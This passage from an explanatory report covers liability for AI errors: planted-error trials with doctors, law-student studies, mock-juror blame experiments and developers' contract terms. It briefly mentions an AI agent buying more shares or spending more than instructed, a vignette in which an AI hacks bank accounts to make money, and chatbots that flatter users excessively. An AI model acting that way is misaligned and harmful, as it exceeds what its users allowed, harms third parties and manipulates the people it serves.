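The company behind the agent may need a licence too. Albu reports the FCA's warning that a business whose agent makes payments or gives financial advice does not avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. A general-purpose chatbot that only discusses somebody's pension may still fall outside the rules. The Mills Review recommended that the FCA examine such chatbots within three to six months. Until that changes, a customer who loses money after following a chatbot's advice may have no regulated firm to complain about and no access to the ombudsman.

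### Unwanted trades

British investors who end up with an unwanted trade have no equivalent of the next-day refund. If a licensed firm manages a customer's investments and its AI agent buys something outside the terms she agreed, the firm has broken its duties and will usually have to compensate her. If she instead connects her own agent to a brokerage account, the broker's terms will often treat any order sent with her login as hers. Suppose the agent buys 1,000 shares at £10 instead of 100, and the price falls to £9.50 before she notices. She has lost £450 on the 900 extra shares, and her only realistic claim may be against the agent's provider.

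She also cannot usually make the seller take the shares back. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. To decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew when he wrote the software. English courts might well find this approach persuasive, but it works only for software that follows fixed rules. When a language model chooses the price, no programmer had that trade in mind, so a court would have to look for the relevant knowledge elsewhere, perhaps in the customer's instructions.

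## Experiments on whether professionals catch AI errors

Courts, medical boards and financial regulators mostly assume that competent professionals will notice mistakes when they review an AI system's output, and the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight. Several research teams have tested this assumption by planting errors in the advice doctors receive.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

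Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan for the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside ordinary reference sources. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other half saw unaltered recommendations.

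Doctors given the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.3 to 19.7 points. The scores are averages over all six cases, so if the whole gap came from the three altered ones, it was about 28 points on those.

The doctors could choose whether to use the AI, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The comparison group had good advice rather than no advice, so the gap between the groups' scores combines two effects. Bad recommendations misled some doctors, and others went without a correct answer that would have helped them. A doctor who rejected a wrong suggestion and then made her own mistake would still have lowered her group's score.

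Experience gives some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The suggestions were simple ratings, without the fluent argument that a language model can supply.

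In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors who work in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered each question alone, saw the AI's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether those passages supported it, and could then change their answer. The researchers recorded answers before and after the AI's advice, so they could see who had abandoned a right answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with doctors correcting 110 wrong answers and giving up 23 right ones.

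In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. The doctors kept the right answer in 31 of these (65%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the citations supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These groups are small. The researchers also didn't vary the citations at random, so convincing citations may have tended to accompany harder questions. The result is still worrying for medical and legal products whose main selling point is that they cite real sources, because a passage about the right disease or area of law can seem to support an answer when it doesn't.

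These tests all differ from ordinary work in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Assistants in real use are seldom wrong half the time, and doctors who rarely see an error may be less suspicious than Qazi's were. His doctors had 12.5 minutes per case, about 31 times as long as the doctor with 300 notes to sign had for each one. But diagnosing a patient is harder than comparing a cefepime dose with a reference table, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. No real patient depended on the answers. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but the trials measure how people respond to a mistake, which may change more slowly than the models.

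### Errors in working clinics

Clinic records show how clinicians respond to errors that a model makes in actual use. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The staff were mostly clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe without being physicians, and in mid-2024 they could ask GPT-4o for feedback on their notes. A panel of physicians judged that 115 of its responses, or 7.8%, contained a potentially harmful recommendation. The clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 cases, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result.

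The clinicians therefore caught at most 42% of the harmful recommendations. They probably noticed fewer, because in 62% of all the encounters they changed nothing in response to the AI. Some of the 48 may have ignored the advice without seeing anything wrong with it. Harmful advice entered the notes more often (58%) than the AI's responses prompted any change (38%), perhaps because the AI tended to go wrong in difficult cases, where the clinicians most wanted help.

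Cardiologists seem to have done better in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, which reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical system from Google. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified the hallucinations, and made fewer errors overall with the system than without it. They often described the hallucinations as mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. But the 6.5% figure relies on their own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they failed to notice.

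### Law students and AI drafts

Trials in law have concentrated on speed and quality. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 made law students much faster at realistic tasks but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) tested two newer tools and also counted hallucinations. In that trial, 127 law students completed six assignments, using no AI for some, OpenAI's o1-preview for others, and Vincent AI, which retrieves real legal sources, for the rest. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025) gives the main figures.

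| Tool | Improvement in quality, on four of six tasks | Time saved, on five of six tasks | Hallucinations in the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | about 10% to 28% | 12% to 28% | 11 |
| Vincent AI | 8% to 15% | 14% to 37% | 3 |

Quality improved mostly because the writing was clearer, better organised and more professional. Evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. The students introduced no more hallucinations with Vincent AI than without AI.

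These counts cover only the hallucinations left in finished assignments, so they don't show how many the tools produced or what share the students removed. If the assignments were evenly split between the three conditions, the students using o1-preview left in about one hallucination for every 23 assignments. At that rate, a student might reasonably feel safe after five or six assignments without one, but a firm that filed thousands of documents would regularly have to answer for hallucinations in court. Both tools are now old, and current products should produce fewer hallucinations.

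An experiment by Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues, described in Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), came closer to testing whether users reject bad suggestions. About 100 law students wrote a legal memo without AI and then revised it with AI. Weaker memos often improved, but students who had written strong ones sometimes made them worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* adds that the students used Gemini 2.5 Pro and had 20 minutes to revise. They all had the same deadline, so the experiment can't show that haste caused the decline. The result is still awkward for law firms, which would naturally choose their strongest writers to review AI drafts.

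The students had no clients and did not risk losing a licence. A practising lawyer has more reason to check a citation and more experience of doing it, but she also has other cases that need her time.

Applying any of these figures to finance would be risky. A loan officer's files are much more alike than a doctor's patients, which might make an unusual file easier to notice or easier to miss. A bank could test its own staff by putting wrong answers about early repayment charges into a sample of AI drafts and counting how many they correct before a customer sees them. A senior manager who had to prove that she took reasonable steps would find that number more useful than a policy requiring human review.

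### How many errors remain after review

Reviewers who catch most errors can still let a lot through if there is enough output. Suppose a system produces N drafts, a share e of them contain a harmful error, and reviewers catch a share c of those errors. The number of errors left is:

N × e × (1 − c)

For a group of hospitals with 100,000 AI drafts a month, this gives:

| Drafts with a harmful error | Errors produced | Left if reviewers catch 42% | Left if they catch 80% | Left if they catch 95% |
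|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 580 | 200 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 58 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | about 6 | 2 | one every two months |

The 42% comes from the Kenyan clinics, and the 80% is a guess from a worked example in De Chiara and colleagues' economic model. If one draft in 1,000 contains an error and doctors catch 80% of errors, a doctor who signs 300 notes a day would miss one about every 17 working days. She might never hear about it, and her record would look excellent, but the hospitals together would have 20 such errors a month.

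At the same rates, reviewers have to read 1,250 drafts to catch one error, which takes about 42 hours at two minutes per draft. That helps explain why a hospital might allow only 24 seconds per draft.

The catch rate may fall as AI systems improve, because a reviewer who has just read hundreds of good drafts has an understandable reason to relax. As an invented example, suppose a better model halves the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, but reviewers come to trust it and catch only 60% of its errors instead of 80%. The hospitals would still be left with 200 uncaught errors a month, because the less careful checking would cancel out the improvement.

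A low catch rate also affects who should pay. In the surgeon example, checking stopped being worthwhile when the AI's reliability, p, reached 0.95. If a check caught only 42% of hallucinations at the same cost, she would stop at about 0.90. At that lower reliability, making the surgeon liable would lose its main advantage, and the case for making the developer pay would begin. This is only a rough indication, because the Kenyan figure comes from very different work.

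### Tested ways to help reviewers

Training alone is evidently not enough to ensure that doctors catch AI errors, since every doctor in Qazi's 2025 trial had completed the course. The doctors might have done even worse without it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. A hospital that defended itself by citing a similar course would have weak evidence that its doctors could catch the errors.

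Signals about each case look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three models from different families supplied the ratings used to set the light. The doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small.

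The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The light seems more likely to have helped, because a general figure is the same whether the next answer is right or wrong. The standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes has the same weakness. But if all three models made the same mistake, a green light might make the doctor more confident in it.

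Explanations have had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). A diagnosis with little or no explanation added 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses added 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

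The researchers conclude that the reasoning helps doctors spot and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice don't really support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists repeated the AI's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. They did worst with the list, matching its wrong first choice 80% of the time. GPT-4 was also somewhat more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), which could account for part of the gain. An older experiment by Jabbour and colleagues used a deliberately biased AI system for medical images. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were right 61.7% of the time with the system's advice alone and 63.9% when it came with explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

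A doctor could also commit to her own answer before seeing the AI's. The doctors in Chanda's study all did this, and still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that the AI contradicted. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether the order helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tried both orders. Doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources in either order, but average scores don't show which order makes a wrong AI answer easier to catch.

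If two reviewers each catch 42% of errors and miss them independently, 34% of the errors remain, and if each catches 80%, only 4% do. But two doctors who read the same plausible draft will probably miss many of the same errors, and each may be less careful because the other is checking, so adding a second reviewer probably helps less than it would if their misses were independent. Neither of the two lawyers in *Mata* looked up the cases before filing them.

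The second reviewer could be another model. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated with newer models), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had AI systems review each other's advice on medical cases. This worked best when a strong model did the final review and the models came from different companies, perhaps because such models make somewhat different mistakes. Some combinations did no better than a single model. More than 80% of the severe errors in the study were omissions, such as leaving out a test that the patient needed. Omissions are particularly hard for a human reviewer to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. A second system that works out its own answer is more likely to catch what is missing.

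### Doctors with AI compared with doctors alone

People make plenty of mistakes without AI, so a professional who misses some of its errors may still do less harm with it than without it. In the Kenyan records, the panel had safety concerns about 37% of the clinicians' original notes and considered 7.8% of the AI responses potentially harmful. Those figures measure slightly different things, but the AI was clearly not the main source of risk in those clinics. The doctors in Chanda's study corrected nearly five wrong answers for every right one they abandoned, although some of the corrections might have come simply from thinking again.

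Wu and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they randomised the conditions. They asked 101 American doctors to write plans for six cases each, modelled on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each doctor handled two cases with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The scores rewarded appropriate actions and penalised harmful ones according to their severity. Doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The differences were statistically significant, but Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. They also calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems.

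The doctors with AI still scored below many of the AI systems working alone, partly because they left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar pattern in an earlier trial, from 2024, in which 50 doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the doctors who had no AI. Human review can therefore make the result worse as well as better. Malpractice law may encourage this by protecting doctors who follow the usual practice.

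The benefits are less certain for real patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a trial in the same Kenyan clinics with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. They gave randomly chosen officers an AI system that commented on their notes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the AI, but its range extended from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Officers with the AI recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. No serious adverse event appeared to result from the AI, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

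The panel in that trial also examined 1,000 cases in which the AI raised its most serious alert. The panel rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, and the panel considered 716 of their decisions unjustified. In these clinics, ignoring good advice seems to have been a bigger problem than accepting bad advice.

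On the present evidence, doctors who use a good AI system probably make fewer mistakes on average than doctors who don't, at least on written cases. A hospital could fairly cite this to defend buying such a system, but the defence would be much weaker if the hospital knew that the system often got doses wrong for people with kidney disease and had done nothing about it. An average improvement also doesn't compensate a patient whose doctor dropped a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

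## Experiments on how jurors and the public assign blame

AI may reduce a doctor's mistakes on average, but a malpractice jury judges a single case in which a patient was hurt. No jury appears to have decided a claim about a clinician's use of generative AI, so researchers have asked ordinary people to judge hypothetical cases.

Most of these experiments use vignettes, short stories written in several versions that differ in a single fact. The researchers randomly assign each participant one version. In a vignette about the cefepime overdose, half the participants might read that the assistant proposed the high dose, and the other half that it proposed the right dose but the doctor raised it. If the second group blamed the doctor more, the assistant's advice would be the reason, since the rest of the story was the same.

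### Doctors who accept or reject AI advice

In an early study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer surveyed about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Participants read a story about a doctor who consults an AI system while treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and the doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose. The treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a low rating suggests a higher risk of liability. The analysis kept 1,356 responses, and most of the people excluded had misunderstood the story.

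Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German doctors. The doctors stood in for the medical experts whom German courts appoint and rely on heavily.

| What the doctor did | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German laypeople | German doctors |
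|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Followed advice to give the high dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the high dose, gave the standard one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose, gave the high one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All four groups gave their lowest average rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose. She had both overruled the AI and departed from usual practice, but comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the effects of these choices. In 2020, following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose she gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68 points.

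In the 2023 American sample, the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their result as a replication, and the order of the four ratings is the same, but the effect is about a third as large. They worded the question somewhat differently, so the smaller effect may not reflect a change in public opinion.

The story came from the 2019 article by Price, Gerke and Cohen, who expected the law to protect doctors who gave the usual care. Participants were less protective of such doctors. In 2020 they rated a doctor who rejected unusual advice slightly less reasonable than one who accepted it, and in the later samples the two ratings were statistically equivalent. Still, all but one of the averages in the table are above the midpoint of 4, so participants mostly leaned towards finding the doctor reasonable even though she had harmed her patient.

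### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

In 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues told participants that a patient or a patient's family was suing a radiologist for missing an abnormality, and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people judged a case about a brain bleed and 682 judged one about lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

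| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of the scans it calls clear are not | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; half of its alerts are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants blamed a radiologist who missed a brain bleed much more when AI had found it than when the radiologist had no AI. When the AI had missed it too, they blamed the radiologist slightly less than one who had no AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

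Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist in both cases, though less in the cancer case. Bernstein explains in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people often think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and become more sympathetic once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the false alarms better than the 1% figure, which makes the AI look excellent. Participants may have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a good system must have been hard to see.

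The reaction to false alarms is also debatable. If half of the alerts are right, an alert means an even chance of bleeding in the brain, which is a strong reason to look again.

Radiologists have a much lower opinion of such alerts. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists about a tool that detects brain bleeds. Only two agreed that they trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. They probably overrule the tool routinely, but a jury would hear mainly about the one alert that was right.

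Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the way a radiologist uses AI affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read that an AI system had correctly flagged a brain bleed but the radiologist had reported none. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, and 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

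The experiment can't show whether the second reading or the independent first one made the difference. According to AJMC (2026), a journal of managed care, nobody knows whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the bleed. The patient in the story had the same brain damage whether the radiologist read once or twice, so a hospital could adopt the routine to win lawsuits without knowing whether it finds more bleeds.

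### The incentive to defer

In the brain-bleed case, 50.0% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had accepted wrong AI advice, compared with 72.9% when the radiologist had rejected correct advice. A professional who expects such verdicts has a reason to follow the AI's advice.

Suppose a doctor disagrees with an assistant about a dose, and either mistake would hurt the patient equally. As a rough guide, she takes these percentages as her chances of losing a lawsuit after each kind of mistake. If *a* is the probability that the assistant is right, her risk of losing is:

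- (1 − *a*) × 0.500 if she follows it
- *a* × 0.729 if she overrules it

Following the assistant is safer for her whenever *a* is above about 0.41, so she would follow it even if she thought it was 55% likely to be wrong. If jurors punished both mistakes equally, she would follow it only when it was more likely to be right than wrong.

The shares of individual participants are not real chances of losing a trial, so the 0.41 shows the direction of the incentive but not its size. In the later chemotherapy experiments, accepting and rejecting unusual advice were about equally safe, so the pressure to defer applied mainly to advice that matched standard care.

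Some deference to AI might be good for patients. In the Kenyan clinics, officers ignored good advice far more often than the AI gave bad advice. But deference is dangerous when the doctor has information the AI lacks, such as a patient's kidney results. A doctor who expects leniency whenever she agrees with the AI also has less to gain from finding its mistakes, which weakens the economic case for making professionals pay.

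One hospital in Shenzhen has written a similar preference into its rules. According to *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine*, a clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for any harm that results. If the clinician and the AI are both wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review how to share liability. An uncertain clinician would therefore be safer agreeing with the AI, but still has some reason to be careful, because a clinician who skips the required verification is also liable.

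### Dividing blame when generative AI is involved

Participants in the medical experiments could blame only the doctor. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reports an experiment in which 199 American mock jurors divided fault by percentage among the victim, the user, the company that deployed a generative AI system, and the system itself. Each juror judged two of four invented cases. In the case closest to professional work, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, and the manuscript later leaked.

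Thirty-six percent of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it. One participant had first assigned 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. The second time, the participant assigned 25% to the author, 30% to the company and 45% to the editor. If the author had lost $100,000 and a court deducted her share of the fault, her compensation would fall from $90,000 to $75,000, although her conduct had not changed.

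When the AI was removed as a party, part of its share went to the victim or the user in 73% of the responses that had blamed it. Much of this could be rescaling, since removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, 27% of responses still shifted blame towards the victim or the user. The 27% figure is better evidence that people move blame away from the company, but even rescaling costs a victim money if she already had a share of the blame.

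This is unlikely to hurt the cefepime patient, because she did nothing wrong. It is more likely to hurt people who act on a chatbot's advice. OpenAI, for example, answered the Raine family's lawsuit by citing their son's misuse of ChatGPT, which gave jurors the option of blaming him.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants to rate blame from 0 to 100 for thefts from bank accounts. When a user told an AI system to make money and the system chose to hack the accounts, participants gave the AI an average of 78 and the user 45. When the AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person did it, they gave the person an average of about 87 and the AI 57.

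The second arrangement is closer to a doctor signing an AI's draft, and it suggests that people will mostly blame whoever acts on the advice. But the thief meant to steal, and a doctor who meant no harm would probably get a lower score.

In another version, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants then blamed the user less, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. A doctor's lawyer would therefore have good reason to tell a jury what the developer failed to test, even if the patient had not sued the developer.

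Blame also depends on what the AI did. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), researchers showed people examples of manipulative chatbot behaviour. When a chatbot's reasoning was opaque, 13 participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and two the user. When it flattered the user excessively, six held the user responsible. These counts are too small to show much more than that people disagree.

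None of these experiments measures how people divide blame among a professional, her employer and the developer, the division that matters most in a hospital, law firm or bank. A study planned by a Romanian team, described in the protocol *From Assistance to Autonomy*, comes close. About 300 adults will rate how much responsibility a surgeon, a hospital and an AI developer each bear for an error, at four levels of AI autonomy. The team has not yet reported results.

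### How responsible an overseer feels

A person overseeing an AI system may judge her own responsibility differently than a jury would. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured such self-judgements, in which 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system gave each participant a choice of six, four, two or one of the six possible actions, and participants could also reject them all. In the last emergency, the drone crashed no matter what they chose.

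Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two or more. The number of actions did not significantly affect how responsible participants held the developer, and Faas and colleagues did not ask about the overseer's employer. They report a significant difference in judgements of the AI's responsibility between participants with one action and those with six, although they write in their abstract that these judgements did not change.

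Decisions became more accurate only when the AI left people a single option, and this also made them feel less responsible. That is awkward for anyone who adds a human overseer both to improve decisions and to have someone responsible for them. A doctor who can only approve a draft or start again might also feel less responsible, but her signature would still be on the order, and jurors might well blame her because of it.

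### What happens in a real case

The medical vignettes describe a common kind of dispute. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that 71.3% of radiology claims in a 30-year analysis involved diagnostic errors. But participants read about a page and answer alone, while real jurors hear evidence for days, receive instructions on the law and deliberate together.

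Some legal instructions may have little effect on how jurors assign blame. In the last phase of the experiment with 199 mock jurors, some participants learned a rule with a sharp cut-off, such as one that denies compensation to a victim who is at least 50% at fault. A calculator showed them what their percentages would cost each side. Only 3.9% of their responses crossed the cut-off, compared with 2.3% among people who had not learned such a rule. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. This result is weak evidence about the effect of instructions on the standard of care, which a malpractice jury has to apply.

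Participants in these experiments did not have to persuade one another, and deliberation could enlarge or erase the differences between versions. Based on the percentages from the brain-bleed case, about seven of twelve jurors would start on the patient's side if there was no AI, and about nine if the AI had found the bleed.

Expert witnesses could matter even more. Stremitzer, who worked on both chemotherapy experiments, acknowledges in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that liability also depends on experts and on how jurors respond at trial. The German doctors rated the fictional doctor's decisions 0.67 points higher than American laypeople did, so expert evidence might make a jury more lenient, although in an American trial the patient's lawyers would find an expert who judged the doctor less favorably.

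Judges also decide what evidence jurors hear. In the brain-bleed case, disclosing the false-alarm rate cut support for the patient by 24 points, so a ruling on whether to admit that figure could decide the verdict. In England, a judge almost always decides a negligence claim without a jury.

Actual rulings leave less room for blaming the AI than the experiments do. The tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected the idea that a chatbot was responsible for its own answers, while more than a third of the mock jurors assigned some fault to an AI system. Judges have also continued to punish lawyers for false citations. ICLR's *The AI Accountability Reckoning* describes *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), in which a federal judge in Alabama sanctioned three attorneys. These sanctions are not a fair test of the experiments, because the judges could not have sanctioned the AI's developer.

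Most malpractice claims settle, so mock verdicts may matter most as predictions of what real jurors would do. If an insurer believes that jurors punish doctors for overruling a correct AI, it will pay more to settle a case in which the hospital's log shows that a doctor did so. The hospital would then have a financial reason to discourage its doctors from overruling the AI, even when the AI is wrong.

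## Contracts, insurance and surveys on who expects to pay

After a patient wins or settles her claim, the companies behind an AI system and their insurers still have to divide the bill, mostly under contracts and policies they signed before the injury. The patient signed none of these, so they are poor evidence of what she can recover in court. They are better evidence of how much risk each company was willing to accept and which companies could shift the rest to others.

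### What two model developers promise

The table compares the standard business terms of two leading developers. It draws on Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, which the company may have revised since.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None; the service and its output come "as is" | The service will broadly match its documentation, but output may be inaccurate |
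| Duty to check output | The customer decides whether output suits its purpose and where a person should review it, and must tell users to check facts | The customer alone must judge accuracy and suitability |
| Most the developer will pay, apart from indemnities | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Claims the developer covers for the customer | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
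| Claims the customer covers for the developer | Those related to the customer's inputs, or to uses that break certain rules | Those related to the customer's own application or content, or to uses that break the agreement |

Both developers also refuse to pay for indirect losses such as lost profits, although OpenAI makes some exceptions. Anthropic's cap expressly applies to claims for negligence and strict product liability. The caps also limit what the customer owes, but this protects a hospital less than it protects the developer, because a wrong dose harms the hospital's patients.

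Under its indemnity, a developer might have to pay a publisher on the product builder's behalf if the drafting assistant copied a page from a drug reference, but it would pay nothing if the assistant proposed a dose that injured a patient. Both developers also exclude some copyright claims that arise because a customer altered the output or combined it with other companies' technology, and product builders routinely do both.

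Developers may accept liability for copyright claims more readily because they chose the training data and can estimate that risk, whereas they often don't know who is using the model to work out drug doses. Large customers had also worried about copyright for years and could ask for protection.

The customer's indemnity to the developer could matter more after an injury. Suppose the builder used OpenAI's model and the cefepime patient sued OpenAI directly. Under the 2025 agreement, the builder would have to cover OpenAI's legal costs and damages if the claim related to the builder's application. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the builder could owe OpenAI far more than it could recover from it for a wrong answer. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, but its lawyers could argue that a dispute over which kidney results reached the model is a claim about the customer's inputs, which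 the indemnity covers. Courts sometimes read such clauses narrowly when the company seeking indemnity was itself careless.

### Extra terms for medicine, finance and agents

OpenAI adds conditions for specialised products such as ChatGPT for Healthcare. Users must verify the information every time and must not rely "primarily or solely on the output" when making decisions about a patient. They also must not use it to analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. These conditions closely resemble two of the tests for exemption from FDA review, so OpenAI probably wrote them with regulators in mind as well as lawsuits. A hospital that allowed 24 seconds to check each note would be ignoring the instruction to verify, and OpenAI could point to that if the hospital sued.

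OpenAI also states, in a clause covering all its services, that they "are not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". That is hard to reconcile with selling a healthcare product whose terms address decisions about patients.

OpenAI states that ChatGPT for Financial Services gives information, not investment advice, and that users remain responsible for their decisions. Although £825 is below most liability caps, a bank that relied on the product to answer the woman with the £200,000 mortgage would struggle to recover that amount from OpenAI, because OpenAI never promised that the answer would be right.

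The terms for OpenAI's agents, which it calls "dots", go further by making users responsible for what the agents do and buy. Users must also set limits, monitor their accounts and report errors promptly to the bank. If a customer told her agent to spend no more than £400 and it spent £700, the provider would first cite a clause like this. Consumer law can strike out unfair terms, so the clause wouldn't necessarily defeat her claim.

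A liability cap based on fees means a small law firm can recover very little from its AI provider. If a sole practitioner pays $600 a year for a business account and loses a client's $40,000 claim by citing a case the AI invented, she could recover at most $600 under a cap of one year's fees.

A hospital or law firm that buys a finished product signs the product builder's contract and may never see the model developer's. A large hospital group can often negotiate a higher liability cap or an indemnity covering patient injuries, while a small clinic usually has to accept the standard terms. The builder has to be careful about what it offers because it can pass little of the cost on to the model developer.

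### Who pays for a $2 million injury

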